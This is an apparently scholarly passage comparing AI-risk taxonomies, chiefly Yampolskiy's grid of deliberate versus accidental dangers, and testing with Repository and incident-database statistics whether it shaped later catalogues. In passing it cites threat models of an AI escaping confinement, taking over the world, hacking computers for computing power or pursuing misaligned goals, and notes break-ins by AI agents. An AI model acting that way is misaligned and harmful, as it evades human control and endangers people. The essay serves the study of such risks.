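All these answers are reasonable, but they would lead a government to spend its money differently. Someone who reads only "misuse" or "malicious use" will think about the criminal, whom everyone would like to punish but who may be the hardest person to influence in advance. A reader who sees the managers' decision listed as a separate fault will ask who had the authority to cut the tests. A coder needs a scheme that includes competition to notice that the rival might have released something just as bad the same week.

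The security schemes are the most useful for an engineer who has to repair the model, because they identify the weakness and when it entered. Critch and Russell's distinction between harm a company failed to foresee and harm it didn't care about would be more useful to a board deciding whether to discipline the managers. For a legislator, the most important question is probably whether one firm's caution would have changed much, since a law can change the behaviour of every firm at once.

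### What the grid still does better

The grid has an advantage in classifying harmful machines that work as intended. Avizienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service, which means the system doing what it is meant to do. A robot soldier that kills the people its owner wants dead has not failed, so there is no fault to classify under their scheme. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse also excludes the robot, since its developer wanted the result. Critch and Russell do cover weapons that states build, but the grid gives deliberate danger a full column, whoever is behind it. This is a good reason to use the grid, whatever one thinks of Yampolskiy's argument that such danger matters most.

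The grid also records when a system becomes dangerous, which neither the responsibility trees nor the division into misuse and accident does systematically. A saboteur inside the company and a hacker who attacks a year after release are both malicious, but background checks on staff will stop only the saboteur. The grid has a column for hardware faults and other causes that involve no human error. Of the other schemes compared here, only the one by Avizienis and colleagues covers these causes as carefully, and it has 31 classes, while the grid has only eight cells.

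A coder can keep those advantages and repair the worst omission by adding two notes to the letter, which takes a minute. One records whether anybody knew of the danger and accepted it, and the other whether a competitor would probably have done the same. The hospital case then reads "b, runner-up c; managers knew that testing was unfinished; rival about to launch."

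## Whether the grid changed what later catalogues counted

Most catalogues of AI dangers now include some that people cause on purpose, as anyone can check by reading them. Yampolskiy gave such dangers a full column in his 2016 grid, but there is only thin evidence that later catalogues include them because of it. Testing that would require some idea of what people would have listed without the grid.

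### What earlier lists held

Yampolskiy complained in 2016 that most AI safety researchers studied poor design and neglected malice. The lists he worked from mostly support his claim.

The catalogue closest to Yampolskiy's own was Alexey Turchin's map of AI failures, posted in July 2015. It sorts failures by the AI's stage of development: before it starts improving itself, while it is breaking out of its confinement, and after it has taken over the world. Turchin says in the post introducing the map, *A map AGI failures modes and levels*, that most of the ideas came from an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two blogs. Pistono and Yampolskiy quote six entries from the map, including an AI that hacks computers to gain calculating power, one that interprets commands literally and one whose goals include causing suffering. These entries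 describe what a system does or wants, without specifying whether anyone intended it.

Yampolskiy cites Turchin's work in his discussions of cells d, e, g and h, for example on systems that build excessive infrastructure for trivial goals. He never cites it for cells a and b, which cover deliberate danger, and had to use other sources for them.

The chapter of *Superintelligence* that Turchin used is about "malignant" failures, which end in human extinction. As Grace explains in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), an AI might do what people asked with destructive consequences they had not foreseen, or spend most of its resources on expanding its infrastructure. It might also create simulated people to learn about psychology and then destroy them. None of these failures requires anyone to want a disaster. But this is only one chapter, and Bostrom may discuss malicious people elsewhere in the book.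 Because Turchin borrowed from the chapter, his list and Bostrom's are not independent evidence of what the field was thinking.

Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, is harder to use as a baseline because it reviews ways of dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Its list of remedies is weak evidence of which dangers people had catalogued. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite the survey for the safety measures that researchers had proposed, and point out that simply inverting the advice would often produce a purposefully dangerous system. Much of the material for a list of malicious designs already existed in papers about avoiding accidents.

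Deliberate danger was unusual in lists of AI catastrophes, but the category was not new outside AI safety. Security researchers had been separating deliberate flaws from accidental ones since at least 1994. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had organised by 2013, and Yampolskiy cites them in cell a. He also quotes his own 2012 warning about intelligent computer viruses. His contribution was to put deliberate dangers in the same table as accidents.

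### Who reused the table

A few later authors reused the table itself. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (Otjacques, 2017), a paper on how companies should report their use of algorithms, reproduces all eight cells. Otjacques, who wrote it for a business ethics certificate in Belgium, applied each cell to machine learning and added his own examples. For cell b, he described an experiment in which stickers on road signs made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign in every test condition. He left out Yampolskiy's argument that deliberate design is the most important problem, but kept the extraterrestrial signal from cell e, while admitting that such cases were futuristic.

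Otjacques is the clearest example of the grid changing what somebody listed. A paper on company reporting would be unlikely to mention signals from space unless its author was filling in a table that had a place for them. In the *AGI safety solutions map*, a companion to his map of failures, Turchin writes that any systematisation creates "free cells" for which people can come up with new entries. He was thinking of solutions, but the same thing can happen with dangers.

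In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) cut the table down to four cells for AI systems that already exist. They kept the On Purpose and By Mistake columns, before and after deployment, and dropped the other two. They sorted documented cases into 15 groups. Seven are in cell a, including fraud, sexual blackmail and disinformation with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). Six are in cell c, including biased algorithms and software based on pseudoscience. Cells b and d have one each.

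Next they looked for cases that could plausibly have turned out worse and killed somebody. They found such cases in six of the eight deliberate groups but only two of the seven accidental ones. This fits Yampolskiy's view that malice is the greater danger. But he is one of the three authors, they made the ratings themselves, and an imaginable deadly outcome may still be very unlikely.

Yampolskiy also returned to the grid in later work on past AI failures, where he repeated his main argument, that malevolent design is the worst case. But the failures he used to introduce the subject were nearly all unplanned: market crashes caused by trading software, accidents with self-driving cars, and chatbots that turned racist.

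Other authors cited the grid without adopting its On Purpose column. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes the grid as based mainly on the stage of implementation and on whether the cause is internal or external, a summary that omits the distinction between deliberate and accidental danger. A citation is therefore poor evidence that Yampolskiy's grid led an author to include malice.

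The AI Risk Repository is by far the largest catalogue to reuse Yampolskiy's grid, and the only one big enough to show which risks a whole literature covers.

### How many listed risks are deliberate

Later catalogues include deliberate dangers about as often as accidents. In the 2026 edition, Slattery and colleagues coded 35% of risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and 30% as unclear or mixed in intent. They found at least one intentional risk in 65 of the 74 documents and at least one unintentional risk in 64.

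The 35% overstates how much belongs in Yampolskiy's On Purpose column, though, because it includes risks from AI systems that pursue their own goals. Risks that people cause deliberately come to about 23%. Unintentional risks from people and AI systems, most of which Yampolskiy would put under By Mistake, come to about 29%.

The timing of the deliberate risks is more surprising. The table shows each kind of human-caused risk as a share of all the risks the team coded for cause.

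| Risks that people cause | Before deployment | After deployment | Both, or time not given | Share before deployment, where one time is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately | 2% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| By accident | 3% | 4% | 2% | 43% |

Deliberate human action after deployment, which roughly matches cell b, is the most common of the 27 possible combinations of entity, intent and timing. Deliberate human action before deployment is among the least common, with about 30 of the 1,480 coded risks. It roughly matches cell a, which covers the danger Yampolskiy considered most important.

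The 3% with some other timing doesn't change the picture much. Depending on whether none or all of those risks arise before deployment, the pre-deployment share is between

$$\frac{2}{2+18+3} \approx 9\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2+3}{2+18+3} \approx 22\%.$$

Rounding in the published figures adds some uncertainty too. The 10% could be anything from about 7.5% to 12.5%.

Among the risks that people cause by accident and that have a stated time, more than two in five arise before deployment. Risk lists therefore do cover development, so a lack of interest in that stage can't explain why they leave out malicious developers.

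In the 2024 edition, the most common combination was unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment. In 2026 that combination came second, with 14%. The share of intentional risks was 35% in both editions, so authors had not become more interested in intent as such. But the share of risks attributed to AI fell from 51% to 42%, and the share attributed to humans rose from 34% to 38%.

Some of this probably comes from which documents the team added. One of the 31 new ones is a 2023 article by Ferrara on "nefarious applications" of generative AI, and a few lists like that can add many entries about misuse. Each risk had only one coder, so the coders may also have read similar descriptions differently from one year to the next. A lead of four percentage points is too small to be strong evidence of which danger the field takes more seriously.

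### Why the cell for malicious builders is nearly empty

Part of the explanation is that the two groups date similar cases differently. Aliman and colleagues describe a fraudster who cloned the voice of a British company's chief executive and obtained about $243,000. They put cases like this in cell a because they see the malicious person as the AI's designer. They also put disinformation there. When Slattery and colleagues explain the grid, their example for cell b is a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain.

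Both placements are defensible because a one-line entry such as "criminals use AI to impersonate people" could describe either building a harmful system, such as a voice-cloning model trained for fraud, or misusing an existing chatbot. If the Repository's coders had moved a third of the 18% into the pre-deployment row, the pre-deployment share of deliberate human risks would have risen from 10% to 40%.

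Weapons raise the same problem. Yampolskiy puts military robots in cell a, which is pre-deployment, but a robot soldier kills people after it is deployed. A coder following the source's wording could easily choose post-deployment, so some of Yampolskiy's leading examples may be among the 18%.

The technology has also changed. In 2016, a person who wanted a harmful AI system would usually have had to build one or break into someone else's. By the time most of the 74 documents appeared, they could open an account with a company that sold a general-purpose model. Yampolskiy foresaw such products, but he treated them as one example in cell b and based his main argument on cell a. Judging by their lists, later authors seem to have worried more about customers misusing these models than about people building harmful systems.

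Slattery and colleagues think there may also be a real gap. They observe that risks caused by people before deployment get very little attention, despite growing concern about dangerous development, and warn that focusing too much on deployed systems could hide threats from development. They don't claim to know what the right balance would be, since that depends on how likely and severe the risks are, which the Repository doesn't record.

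### What happens when people count incidents

Lists of possible dangers can be partly checked against records of harm. According to its *MIT* page, the AI Incident Database has 988 incidents with codes from the Causal Taxonomy. A language model assigned the codes, and the count is undated.

| | Listed risks, 2024 | Listed risks, 2026 | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 777 | 1,725 | 988 |
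| Intentional | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% | 57% |
| Intent unclear or mixed | 27% | 30% | 1% |
| Attributed to humans | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Attributed to AI | 51% | 42% | 71% |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% | 97% |

When unclear cases are excluded, 43% of the incidents are intentional, compared with 50% of the listed risks. When they are included, deliberate harm is more common among the incidents, but only because the model almost never labelled an incident "unclear". News reports usually contain more evidence of intent than a line in a list, but the model chose "other" for only 12 of the 988 incidents, so some of its labels are probably guesses.

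The totals for entity and intent also don't fit together as expected. The model coded 416 incidents as intentional but attributed only 281 to humans and 8 to something other than humans or AI. Even if all 289 of those were intentional, at least 127 incidents must have been coded as both "AI" and "intentional". It seems more likely that the model often recorded the tool as the entity and the user's purpose as the intent, as with a forged video used for fraud, than that it treated many AI systems as pursuing goals. In that case, the 28% attributed to humans is too low, and deliberate human acts could account for as much as 42% of incidents.

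Cell a is even emptier here than in the Repository. Only 22 incidents are coded as pre-deployment, so even if all of them were deliberate, they would make up about 5% of the intentional incidents. These counts are little evidence of when the dangers arose, because the database collects events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and people mostly come into contact with a system once it is in use.

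Counts of incidents depend more on how often a harm is reported than counts of risks do. An author listing risks typically mentions fraud once or twice, however common it is, whereas each reported fraud can be a new entry in a database of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation therefore make up 193 of the incidents, or about 20%, compared with 4% of the risks in the Repository's 2024 edition.

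The reverse is true of AI systems that pursue their own goals. They make up 8% of the risks in that edition. Among the incidents, AI safety and failures has 261 entries, and 253 of those are about systems that were unreliable or not capable enough. Misaligned goals and the domain's other subjects therefore account for at most eight entries, under 1% of all incidents, though the count may not include the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. A catalogue of risks can cover a danger at length before it has caused many incidents, and that danger may still be the most important one.

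Uneven reporting also distorts the incident counts. Aliman and colleagues acknowledge that harm from AI can go unreported or even unnoticed. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice will probably go to the police, and a newspaper may hear of it. But a saboteur who corrupts a model in training hopes nobody will find out, and armies don't usually publish accounts of their weapons in use. Sabotage and military weapons are the main examples in cell a, so the counts would understate that cell even if coders made no mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that answer questions about its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

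Between a quarter and two-fifths of recorded incidents seem to involve someone who acted intentionally. This supports the claim that deliberate harm belongs in a catalogue, but the incidents can't confirm that the catalogues have the proportions right.

### Whether the grid was the cause

The Repository can't be used to compare catalogues from before and after the grid, because none of its 74 documents is older than 2016. Of these, 69 date from after 2020. The other five are the grid itself, another 2016 document whose first author is Meek, two from 2018 and one from 2020. Slattery and colleagues found intentional risks in both 2016 documents. Since the two documents came out in the same year, Meek probably did not get the idea from the grid.

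The Repository's codes can't show whether Yampolskiy's grid changed what later catalogues counted, either. The team began with his distinction between deliberate and accidental causes and applied a version of it to everyone else's work, so they would have found deliberate risks in those documents even if the people who wrote them had never heard of him.

Judging by the team's other taxonomy, misuse would have been one of the main headings even if they had never read Yampolskiy. They based that taxonomy on Weidinger and colleagues' scheme for language-model risks, which already had "Malicious Uses" as one of its six areas. In the 2024 edition, the domain that grew out of this area covered 14% of the risks and appeared in 68% of the documents.

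At least two other good explanations exist for why so many authors wrote about deliberate harm. One is the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which was entirely about the subject. Yampolskiy cited it for the On Purpose column in his later work on AI failures. The report may not be completely independent of the grid, because Brundage spoke just before Yampolskiy at the 2016 workshop and could have heard him present it, though sharing a morning session is weak evidence of influence.

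The spread of language models is probably the stronger explanation. Someone listing the dangers of a chatbot that anyone can use would hardly need the 2016 grid to think of scams and fake news. Later catalogues also had more prominent work to follow. A 2021 preprint by Weidinger and colleagues on harms from language models averaged 277 citations a year, compared with 15 for Yampolskiy's paper, according to Google Scholar counts that Slattery and colleagues collected in November 2025.

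A more direct test would compare documents that cite the grid with others from the same year that don't. If the first group listed more systems built to do harm, that would be some evidence of influence, although authors who already worried about malice might be more likely to cite Yampolskiy. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports at most the claim that the grid shaped how the Repository and a few papers sort deliberate danger. The wider literature would probably have listed deliberate danger without the grid.
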